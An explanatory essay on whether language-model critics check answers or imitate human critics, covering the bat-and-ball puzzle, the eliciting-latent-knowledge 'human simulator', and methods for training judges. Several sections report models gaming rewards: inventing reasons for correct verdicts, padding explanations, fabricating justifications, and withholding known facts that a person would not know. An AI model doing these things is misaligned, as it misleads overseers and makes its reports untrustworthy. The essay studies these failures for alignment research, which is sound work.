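# Do language models verify, or merely imitate human critics?

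## What separates checking an answer from imitating a critic

Large language models can judge text as well as write it. Given a question and a proposed answer, a model can output a verdict on whether the answer is correct and a critique explaining what is wrong with it. When a model judges its own answer, this is called self-critique. Developers use these judgements to grade other models' work and to prompt a model to revise its drafts. But models learn to write criticism largely from criticism that people wrote, so an objection may come from checking the answer or from predicting what a person would write at that point, and the wording can be the same in either case.

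A short puzzle shows the difference between checking an answer and imitating a critic. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Suppose the proposed answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, which is ten cents too much. A model that does this arithmetic rejects the answer, while a model that predicts a hasty reader's reaction approves it, because 10 cents looks right to hasty readers.

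Human readers find the answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle very appealing. Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) made the puzzle one of three items in a test of whether people override a first impulse. A third of the 3,428 respondents, most of them American undergraduates, got none of the three right. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of people would solve the puzzle. In 2023 Frederick and Andrew Meyer followed up with 59 studies. Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* reports that nearly half of their online participants kept the answer 10 cents after the experimenters told them it was wrong. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) describes a version in which the instructions gave the answer and asked people to type it into the blank, and 23 percent still got it wrong. So "10 cents is right" is a good prediction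 of what many human readers would conclude, even though the ball doesn't cost 10 cents.

The puzzle is so famous that a model can object to "10 cents" from memory, without doing the arithmetic. Early language models fell for problems of this kind, and *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 overcame those errors. But a correct verdict on the original wording is weak evidence that a current model is checking, and a version with new numbers and a new story is a better test.

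### Three sources of an objection

*Verification* is a computation whose result depends on whether an answer is correct, and which causes the model's judgement of that answer. If a model internally arrives at $1.20 but bases its verdict on something else, it hasn't verified the answer. A model can also verify an answer and still judge it wrongly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined model judges on ARC, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from worked examples. Judges that rejected a correct answer had typically tried to check it but inferred a slightly wrong rule.

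A *human simulator* is a model that outputs what a human critic would say, including where that critic would be wrong. Its output depends heavily on which human it simulates. A model simulating a hasty reader approves the answer of 10 cents, but one simulating a mathematics teacher objects.

*Surface imitation* produces critique-like text from cues such as style, length or plausibility, without checking the answer or modelling any particular critic. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) describes a method in which a small learned predictor scores lines of reasoning so that a language model can follow the promising ones. Its failure analysis uses the bat-and-ball problem, in which one line of reasoning subtracts $1.00 from $1.10 and concludes that the ball costs 10 cents. Because that line reads smoothly, the predictor may score it highly, and the search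 may then never reach the algebra that gives 5 cents. The high score would come from the text's fluency, and nothing in the process represents a person who falls for the trick.

Surface cues also affect the verdicts of full-sized language models. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 model judges on a benchmark in which the better-looking of two answers is always the worse one. The judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The problem persists in newer models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests for bias and found that the median judge built on a 2026 model changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) planted irrelevant details about an answer's origin, date or author and found that judges often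 switched verdicts without mentioning them, so a reader can't rely on a judge's stated reasons to find the cue.

These results are evidence that model judges don't always verify answers, but they don't rule out that the judges sometimes do. Most verdicts stayed the same when the cues changed, and a bad final verdict doesn't show what the model computed before reaching it. Surface imitation is also hard to distinguish from the simulation of a careless person, because careless people rely on surface cues too.

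The three processes should give different results on carefully chosen cases. The last example below uses another of Frederick's puzzles, in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

| Case | Example | Verification | Human simulator | Surface imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw people catch | "The ball costs $2" | Objects | Objects | Objects, because the figure looks implausible |
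| A flaw people miss | "The ball costs 10 cents" | Objects | Approves | Approves if the text reads well |
| A sound answer people reject | "The ball costs 5 cents", put to someone sure that it costs 10 | Approves | Objects | Depends on the wording |
| A flaw with no surface cue | "2x + 13 = 37, so 2x = 26, and the bagel costs 13 cents" | Objects | Objects only if the critic would redo the subtraction | Approves |

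All three columns match for flaws that people catch. These cases dominate training data because people labeling answers as right or wrong mark a flawed answer as right when nobody notices the flaw. More data of the same kind therefore cannot show which process a model has learned, however well the model scores.

Surface imitation is easier to weed out than a human simulator. It takes flaws that leave the style intact, such as the wrong subtraction in the bagel problem, and labellers patient enough to find them. Distinguishing verification from a human simulator requires cases where the human critic is wrong and another source, such as a calculator or a proof checker, supplies the truth. Training on a mistaken human label favours the simulator over a model that verifies the answer.

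### Where the question comes from

In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, described a general form of the problem. In his example, developers train an AI both to make money and to answer questions, but they train it to answer using only questions that people can answer reliably. The AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, and the developers would want it to mention the merger when asked. "Answer honestly" fits all of its training examples, but so does "predict how a person would answer", and an AI following the second policy would leave out the merger whenever a person would not have known about it.

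*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the vocabulary that most later work uses for this contrast. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on episodes simple enough for them to follow.

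Two reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* outputs what a person would believe after watching the video. As long as people judge the episodes correctly, the two give identical answers and so, as Christiano and colleagues point out, have identical training loss (the error score that training reduces). Their answers differ when a thief leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal. The predictor had to represent the swap to predict the picture, so the direct translator reports it, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

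Improving the labels rules out reporters that simulate weaker critics, but a reporter that simulates a stronger critic can still fit the data. Suppose a person who knows a secret way to tamper with the camera operates the vault and also writes the labels. Training now penalises the mistakes of a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, one who checks for every trick a person could think of, fits the new data perfectly. How worrying this is depends on the aim. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works in the worst case, so a single plausible failure was enough for them to reject a method. They show that training could produce a human simulator, but they don't estimate how often it does. Which reporter takes fewer bits to specify is a separate dispute.

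In the vault example, the predictor already has the relevant fact, and the only open question is whether the reporter passes it on. Self-critique differs because a language model judging a proof may have no verdict until it works through the proof, and that work is part of verification. The example also shows that a system can act as a human simulator, reporting that the diamond is safe, even when it contains the information that the diamond is gone. Researchers still use the pair of terms for language models, as in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training a model under several grades of oversight so that it generalises to a better evaluator than any it had in training.

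### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, splits "echidna" into "ech", "id" and "na". The model's basic task is next-token prediction: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every token that might follow. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to lower the loss. For a text of n tokens the loss is

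−[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)],

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss (using natural logarithms), and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Only the probabilities enter the formula. If a reviewer's next word was "wrong" and the model gave it 0.9, the loss is the same whether the 0.9 came from a sum, from a model of the reviewer or from the look of the page.

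The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which a series of layers then updates. The vector for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state. Layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, while the model processes "10 cents", an attention head can carry over information about "$1.10" from the question. After the last layer, the model computes an output score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. To get a yes-or-no answer, a researcher can ask for "yes" or "no" and compare the scores of those two tokens. The difference between the two scores is called the margin, and its sign determines the answer.

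In these terms, a model verifies an answer if some of its hidden states differ according to whether the answer fits the question, and this difference changes the margin. The model can also write out the sum in words. Each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so part of a check can take place in the text.

Language models are usually trained in stages. The first stage uses a vast collection of text, and Williamson compares the result to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, including its insults and gibberish. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as good critiques by paid reviewers. Developers may also reward outputs that people or programs rate highly. When someone asks a chatbot to find a mistake, its response is the result of all this training.

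### When imitating a critic takes a check

Williamson argues that a system trained to predict text can do more than imitate. As an example, he hides one symbol in the middle of a proof in Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. Any mathematician can guess that the symbol names a point, but identifying which point with near certainty requires reading the previous page and understanding the geometry. Williamson concludes that a system that predicts such symbols very well must have some sort of understanding.

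Some words in a critique are hard to predict without checking the answer. A teacher might comment on the bagel problem, "There is a slip in the second step, since 37 minus 13 is 24, not 26." Most of these words follow from the genre, but a model that reliably predicts "second" and "24" on fresh problems has to find the slip. Predicting a text can even be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a reader who must predict the primes from the product has to factor it. Similarly, a reviewer may have spent an afternoon on a proof before writing "the lemma fails", while a model has to predict "fails" using only the computation in its layers.

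To imitate a competent critic, a model may have to do the critic's check, in which case it meets the definitions of both a verifier and a human simulator. The two behave differently when the critic would make a mistake. A verifier that finds a total of $1.20 rejects the answer, while a thorough simulator of a hasty reader could find the same total and still approve, because the reader would never have added the prices up.

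Williamson's argument is limited, however, because it concerns what very good prediction requires, and a given model may predict critiques only fairly well. Many of the words in a critique follow from the genre and are easy to learn, so a model can remove much of its loss on critiques before it locates a single error. Checking the answer would lower the loss further, but training does not necessarily produce a model that checks.

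### Checking without self-knowledge

Verifying an answer doesn't require introspection, although the term "self-critique" suggests it does. Checking "10 cents" takes only the question, the answer and some addition. The check doesn't depend on who proposed the answer or how they came by it, so a model that can check its own answer this way can also check someone else's.

The evidence on self-access mostly fits this picture. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict whether a model would answer exam questions correctly. Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. Llama3-70B answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so a predictor that always output "correct" would have done about as well. The comparison is therefore much less informative about the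 predictors' skill than about self-access. When the predictors could also read Llama's responses, Qwen judged them more accurately than Llama did, apparently because Qwen knew more of the answers.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. Over all questions, the model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage, but the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, which could have hidden an advantage. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own hidden states were better by about 5% for factual recall and no better for mathematics. This would make sense if the advantage comes from information about whether that model has stored a given fact. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*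 (2026) also reports some self-knowledge: models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But predicting what a model will do is a different task from judging whether its answer is true, and a model could be poor at the first and still verify well.

### One model, different questions

A single model may verify in one setting and not in another. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models pushed back more on a false statement when the user asked them to verify it than when the user made the error while asking for information. This gap was smaller for the Qwen 3.5 models than for others. Models also challenged a false statement less when the user attributed it to a textbook than to a friend. Trusting textbooks is often sensible, but a model that does so is judging the claim by its source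 instead of checking it.

The mixture can also occur within a single judgement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that in 89 to 100 percent of the wrong approvals in its ARC experiments, the judge accepted the rule that the other model proposed, ran through that model's worked examples, and never tried the rule on the held-out grid. The judge did some checking, but it took the rule itself for granted. In the bat-and-ball problem, the equivalent would be to confirm, correctly, that $1.10 minus $1.00 is 10 cents and then approve 10 cents as the answer.

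## What different ways of training a critic reward

Whether a critic verifies answers or imitates people depends partly on its training. Developers can train it on critiques people wrote, on ratings people gave its own critiques, or on known facts about which answers were right, and each method rewards a different kind of critic.

### Copying human critiques

The simplest method is to collect human critiques and train a model to predict them. For a question q, an answer a and a human critique c, training minimises

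−log p(c | q, a),

which is the next-token loss summed over the tokens of the critique. If h is the distribution of critiques that people write about this answer, the average loss equals the entropy of h plus the divergence of the model's distribution from h. The model can't change the entropy, and the divergence is zero only when the model gives every critique the probability that people give it. So the best-fitting critic reproduces the human distribution, mistakes included.

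Suppose 70 of 100 reviewers approve "the ball costs 10 cents" and 30 object. A model that objects with probability 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.61 on the verdict. A model that objects with probability 0.99 is right far more often, but its average loss is about 3.2. Likewise, if no reviewer mentions a certain security hole, the best-fitting model never mentions it either, even if its hidden states contain the information.

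OpenAI's 2022 critique models learned from human-written critiques in this way. Better reviewers raise the standard, but the target remains what the reviewer wrote.

### Rewarding critiques that raters prefer

Instead of copying critiques, a model can write its own and learn from people's ratings of them. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, to maximise

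E[r(q, a, c)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where r is the predicted rating, π is the critic, π₀ is the model it started from, and the KL term is a penalty for moving away from π₀. The optimum multiplies the starting probability of each critique by exp(r/β) and rescales. With β = 1, if a false objection is rated two points above a true one, training makes it about 7.4 times more likely relative to the true one. Truth enters only through the rater, so this method favours whatever the rater finds convincing.

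In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried to make OpenAI's raters harder to fool. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the code and looked for bugs it missed at least once in three tries. They then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one assembled from their own bug descriptions. They scored each critique on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained nitpicks or fake problems, and how good it was overall. The reward model learned to predict the overall rankings.

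Knowing one real bug gave contractors something to check a critique against. Without a known bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

The resulting critic, CriticGPT, caught more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But CriticGPT also invented bugs, and it produced fewer nitpicks and fake problems than ChatGPT but many more than people did. Among the models McAleese and colleagues tested, those that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the right one.

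CriticGPT's catches of inserted bugs are fairly good evidence that it verifies code. Naming a particular bug in unfamiliar code takes more than a general suspicion, and the inserted bugs left no obvious trace in the style, since small classifiers struggled to tell altered code from unaltered code. But most of the training code contained a bug, so a critic that always objected would have been right most of the time, and the catch rate doesn't count false alarms on sound code. CriticGPT also learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, which looks more like fitting the training data than checking code in general.

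Two further experiments used answers without inserted bugs. In the first, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated flawless, most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second annotators who saw no critique gave answers rated flawless a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Part of that gap may be because the critiques persuaded the contractors who read them, and part is because the 24% covers only answers the critic objected to. The second experiment used competition programming, where a test suite shows which of two programs works. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors pick the working program.

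*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI now uses a code reviewer on all of its internal pull requests (proposed code changes) and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. But these reactions are human ratings, and developers can approve of a comment without testing it.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

When an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker supplies the truth, developers can reward the verdict directly. If v is the critic's verdict and y is the truth, the reward is

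R = 1 if v = y, and 0 otherwise.

The average reward is the probability that the verdict is right, so the best critic gives whichever verdict is more likely to be right, given everything it can compute. A critic now loses reward for making the same mistake as a hasty reader, which removes the main advantage of a human simulator. However, the grader has to be sound. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such graders, points out that a model can learn to exploit a grader's systematic errors, but not its random ones.

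A critic can also earn this reward without checking the answers. If 80% of the training answers are wrong, a critic that rejects everything earns 0.8 on average. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a critic can increase its reward by using length as a clue.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, guarded against the simplest of these shortcuts. They trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, one to solve the problems and the other only to judge solutions. The judging copy wrote its own solutions, a program checked the final answers against a key, and the copy was rewarded for correctly stating whether each solution was right. Every training batch held equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so giving the same verdict every time would earn an average reward of only 0.5. To test whether the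 skill carried over, they then had the models judge solutions written by a different model.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.58% | 45.95% | 62.31% |
| 3 billion | 59.82% | 55.19% | 65.69% |
| 7 billion | 64.46% | 68.84% | 69.50% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't correspondingly improve verification. Their two smaller models fit this conclusion, but the largest doesn't fit it well, because training it to solve problems raised its judging accuracy by 4.38 points, nearly as much as training it to judge did. Three models from one family are too few to tell whether the asymmetry fades with size.

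Training to judge carried over to solving. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the copies trained to judge solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems, from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the copies trained to solve. The largest judging copy also used about a quarter as many tokens as the largest solving copy. Chen and colleagues also planted mistakes in half-finished solutions and asked models to continue them. The judging model recovered more often than the solving model.

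The best evidence here that the critics learned to verify is that they also got better at solving problems. A critic that reworks each problem to judge a solution gets practice at solving, but learning only how wrong solutions tend to look would be unlikely to improve its mathematics. However, a general shift towards shorter and tidier answers could explain part of the gain.

The balanced batches don't remove every shortcut either. They contain equal numbers of right and wrong solutions overall, but not for each question, so a critic could still do better than chance by rejecting solutions to hard-looking problems. The test accuracies have a similar weakness. If 60% of the solutions in the test set were right, a critic that approved all of them would score 60%. A stricter test would pair a right and a wrong solution to the same question, matched in length and style.

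### Right verdicts with invented reasons

None of these precautions affect the written critique, because the reward for a correct verdict doesn't depend on it. A critic that judged three answers to the price puzzles correctly but made up every reason would still earn the reward for all three verdicts.

| Answer | Critic's verdict | Critic's reason | Actual reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The ball costs 10 cents" | Wrong | "The ball must cost more than the bat" | The pair would cost $1.20 |
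| "2x + 13 = 37, so 2x = 26, and the bagel costs 13 cents" | Wrong | "The equation should be 2x − 13 = 37" | 37 minus 13 is 24 |
| "The ball costs 5 cents" | Right | "The bat costs exactly $1.00" | The bat costs $1.05 and the pair $1.10 |

If training rewards correct verdicts, this critic gets three out of three, so there is nothing to correct. Training on human critiques penalises the critic if those critiques give the actual reasons, because it assigns them a low probability. But this method penalises any difference from what people wrote, including a true reason that nobody wrote down. If training uses human ratings, the result depends on the rater. Someone who redoes the subtraction will mark the second critique down, while someone in a hurry may rate it highly because it mentions an equation.

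Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured this problem using access rules that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. A model explains each decision by citing features, and a program computes exactly which features mattered. A reward for stating the right decision ranked explanations no better than chance, favouring the less faithful of two explanations 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half.

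Arunkumar and colleagues then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on that reward. In 137 of 150 training steps the model learned nothing, because all its sampled explanations stated the right decision and so earned the same reward. The faithfulness of its reasons fell from 0.731 to 0.714 on a scale up to 1. Training on an exact score for the reasons raised faithfulness to 0.871 on average.

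Scoring the model's reasons incompletely did more harm than not scoring them at all. One version of the score checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. Its score reached 0.940 while its true faithfulness fell to 0.667. CriticGPT's long lists of complaints are a milder case of the same problem.

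Rewarding outcomes alone can also make a model's stated reasons worse. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions from retrieved documents. When only correct answers were rewarded, fabricated justifications rose from 16.5% to 31.8% during training. A reward that also required support from the documents brought them down to 4.7% without reducing accuracy. These models were justifying answers and decisions, not criticising someone else's work, but rewarding a critic only for correct verdicts leaves its reasons unchecked in the same way.

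Existing judges often pick the right response for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) asked models which of two responses people preferred, and counted a model's critique as flawed if it didn't match the human one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right preference with a flawed critique at a rate of 33.62%, and a 7-billion-parameter model built for judging did so at 44.24%. Models very rarely reached the right answer through flawed reasoning when they solved mathematics problems. A bad derivation seldom produces the right number, whereas guessing between two responses picks the better one half the time. Some of the critiques counted as flawed may have made good points that the human missed.

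### Checking the reasons too

The obvious repair is to reward the reasons as well. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this for mathematical proofs. Experts scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier wrote an analysis listing the issues it found and ended with a score s′. If the format was right, it earned

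1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the experts' score. The formula gives an unsure verifier a reason to hedge. If a proof has a 40% chance of deserving 1, a 20% chance of deserving 0.5 and a 40% chance of deserving 0, then the middle score earns 0.6 on average and either extreme earns 0.5. A score of 0.5 may therefore mean that the verifier couldn't tell.

Shao and colleagues' own concern was that a verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof while describing issues that didn't exist. They trained a second verifier, which they call a meta-verifier, to read the analysis and judge whether the issues were real and justified the score. Its training data came from experts who had graded such analyses. They then multiplied its grade into the reward:

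R = R_format · R_score · R_meta.

If a proof deserves a score of 0.5, a verifier that gives 0.5 and names the actual gap earns 1 × 1 = 1. A verifier that gives 0.5 but invents every fault it names earns 1 × 0 = 0. Approving the proof outright earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so a verifier that can't find the gap is now rewarded more for approving the proof than for inventing a fault.

With the new reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The 0.96 may overstate the quality of the analyses. The meta-verifier that graded them also supplied part of the reward, so the verifier may have learned to satisfy this particular grader. The grading rules also require the meta-verifier to accept an analysis that finds no faults, even if the proof is obviously wrong. Missed faults therefore reduce the verifier's reward only if they make the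 score less accurate, so a verifier that names one fatal error and overlooks three others can still earn full reward.

The unchanged accuracy is also ambiguous. The verifier may have been finding real flaws all along but describing them carelessly. Or it may have been scoring proofs partly by their general look, and the new reward taught it to search for a real flaw to match the score. In the second case, the check wouldn't count as verification because it would come after the verdict and have no effect on it.

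The system's results in use are better evidence. The final model both wrote and verified proofs, and human experts assessed its work. It solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 verification attempts. A verifier that mostly responded to style would have let some polished but wrong proofs through. The results also depend on how well the model writes proofs, so they don't isolate its skill at verifying them.

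Shao and colleagues also trained the proof writer to criticise its own proofs. Before this training, when asked to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward gave the proof a weight of 0.76 and the self-critique a weight of 0.24. A writer that produces a worthless proof now receives nothing for rating it as correct and 0.24 for assessing it accurately. The self-critique counts as accurate if it agrees with the verifier's score, and in the last two rounds of training the verifier's own labels came from an automated process instead of human annotators. The best self-critique under this reward therefore predicts the verifier's output, including its mistakes, just as a human simulator predicts a human's judgement.

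A second verifier helps only if judging a critique is easier than writing one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 people in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. On school mathematics questions, participants were right 66.29% of the time answering alone, 82.50% critiquing two other people's answers, and 90.62% judging two critiques of those answers. Some of the gain comes from the extra work in each later stage, since a majority vote among critiques with the same total effort reached 86.61%. Wen and colleagues also found that current AI models had notable limitations as critics of critiques, so the human result may not hold when the second verifier is a model.

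*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also trained a proof verifier with a meta-verifier's reward, so that it would do more than predict whether a proof was good or bad. Its pipeline runs the verifier eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it. The pipeline's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.1, substantially higher than that of GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting. This score reflects the eight runs as well as the reward.

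### Where the true reasons come from

Rewarding a critic for its reasons requires a standard to compare them with, and some recent systems take that standard from people. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a measure of how well the model's list of reasons matches human reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human critiques into reusable criteria and rewards new critiques for meeting them. Both penalise a critic that invents reasons. But they also return to judging the written critique against human ones, so a critic gains little from finding a real flaw that no person listed.

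For code, the standard can come from running the program. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a critic to predict whether a program passes, to score passing programs above failing ones, and to name the type of failure that occurred when the program ran, such as a timeout or a syntax error. The failure type is a fact about the program that doesn't depend on what a reviewer would have written, but it is coarse. If most failing programs fail in the same way, a critic can often name the type without finding the fault. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains its proof verifier in more detail, to label every step of a proof, using labels grounded in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A critic that has to identify where a proof first goes wrong can't rely on a general impression of the whole proof.

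A counterexample is a stronger kind of reason, because it proves that a program is faulty. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) rewarded a critic with r for the verdict "buggy" if it came with an input that made the program fail, and with b for the verdict "correct", which was deliberately left unchecked. If the critic's counterexamples work with probability p, then on a buggy program "buggy" earns pr on average and "correct" earns b. With r = 1, p = 0.7 and b = 0.8, the critic averages 0.7 for "buggy" and 0.8 for "correct", so it does better by approving the program even though it could usually show the bug.

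Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small code models at different ratios of pr to b. At a ratio of 0.95, both models ended up approving nearly all buggy programs. At a ratio of 2, they caught most of the bugs and still recognised correct programs about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called roughly half of the correct programs buggy, even though objecting to a correct program is never rewarded. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that updates on buggy programs also push the model towards saying "buggy" elsewhere. How readily a critic objects can therefore depend on the relative rewards as well as on what it finds. In a parallel experiment with logic puzzles, probes fitted before training could still separate the two kinds of case after the model had stopped reporting the difference, so a critic trained not to report a difference may still have the information.

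### Rewarding the revision

Developers can reward a critique based on the corrections that follow it, rather than judging the critique itself. In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model write a solution, a critique of it and then n corrections. If m of the corrections reached the right answer, the critique received a reward of m/n, minus 1 if hand-written rules detected an invented fault. Without this deduction, a critique that invented a fault in a correct solution would still receive the full reward of 1 if the model ignored it, because every correction would also be right.

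Success after a critique also doesn't show that the critique identified a fault. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) rewarded a critic according to whether another model, which stayed fixed, then completed its task. On questions that required combining several facts, the critic raised that model's success rate by 25.31 percentage points. On tasks that the critic could solve in one pass, however, it could learn to write out the whole solution for the other model to copy. Such a critic must be able to solve the task, but it doesn't have to examine the answer it is supposed to criticise. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) prevents this by using a judge to assess whether the critique targets a real weakness, whether the revision addresses it, and whether that aspect of the work improves. The method is meant for writing tasks with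 no answer key, so whether a weakness counts as real again depends on what convinces a judge.

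## Whether checking or imitating is simpler to learn

When every label in the training data is correct, a verifier and a human simulator fit the data equally well, so something other than the data must determine which one training produces. One possible factor is simplicity. If training tends to find solutions that take little information to specify, it will favour whichever of the two takes less. Researchers have different intuitions about which is simpler. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano reports that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expect sufficiently capable models to generalise to honest answers. But he worried that the human simulator is simpler, because a model that already predicts people may need very little extra machinery to output what they would say.

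### Measuring simplicity in bits

The minimum description length principle gives simplicity a number. Under this principle, the best hypothesis H is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(data | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to specify H, and L(data | H) is the number of bits it takes to encode the data for someone who already has H. The second term equals −log₂ p(data | H), which is the usual training loss measured in bits.

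Suppose the data are 1,000 verdicts, about half "right" and half "wrong". A hypothesis that treats every verdict as a coin flip takes almost no bits to specify, but encoding the verdicts with it takes one bit each, or 1,000 in total. A table of all the verdicts predicts them perfectly but takes 1,000 bits to specify. A rule that takes 200 bits to specify and gives each actual verdict a probability of 0.999 needs only 1.4 more bits to encode the verdicts. Its total of about 201 bits is the smallest of the three.

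We can also read description length as probability by giving each hypothesis H a prior weight of 2^−L(H). Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by p(data | H), so the hypothesis with the shortest total description length is also the most probable. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so a hypothesis 10 bits longer than its rival starts out about 1,000 times less likely.

### Christiano's bit counts

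In 2021 Christiano illustrated the problem with invented figures. A model answers questions using a world model that includes people and takes about a trillion bits to specify. A direct translator also needs 10,000 bits of rules for putting the world model's contents into natural language. A human simulator instead needs only 1,000 bits, to locate the part of the world model that predicts what the labeller will write.

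The direct translator takes N + 10,000 bits in total and the human simulator takes N + 1,000, a difference of 9,000 bits. A prior of 2^−L(H) therefore favours the simulator by a factor of 2^9,000. With a factor this large, the result depends much more on which count is larger than on the exact counts.

Christiano's figures assume correct labels. To see what wrong labels do, add an assumption that isn't part of Christiano's example: each hypothesis gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to any label it disagrees with. A contradicting label then costs log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while an agreeing label costs almost nothing. Now suppose an expert goes through the labels and corrects some of the human mistakes. Each correction contradicts a simulator of the ordinary labeller, so some 900 corrections cancel the gap. Each mistake left in place contradicts the direct translator and widens the gap by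 10 bits. With c corrected and u uncorrected mistakes, the gap is roughly

9,000 + 10(u − c) bits.

If the data contain 2,000 mistakes, the expert has to correct about 1,450 of them before the direct translator catches up. The result also depends on the error allowance. If the allowance is one wrong label in ten for each hypothesis, a contradiction adds only about 3 bits more than an agreement does, and closing the gap takes about 2,800 corrections.

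The corrections also introduce a third hypothesis, a simulator of the expert. Later in the example, Christiano puts the length of a simulator of a more careful labelling process at 2,000 bits. At 10 bits per contradiction, about 100 corrections are enough to make the expert's simulator shorter overall than the ordinary labeller's. Further corrections don't help the direct translator against the expert's simulator, because that simulator predicts every one of them.

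### The two-stage proposal

Christiano also proposed a way to remove the direct translator's disadvantage. The 10,000 bits specify how language relates to the world. The people in the world model use language too, so specifying how language works should reduce the number of bits needed to specify the people. Christiano suggested that this saving could offset the bits used by the honest part of the model.

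The saving works like a hint. Specifying one number out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. If only a quarter of the numbers pass some test, and the chosen number is sure to pass it, 8 bits are enough. In general, if a fraction q of the candidates pass a test, knowing that the chosen one passes saves −log₂ q bits.

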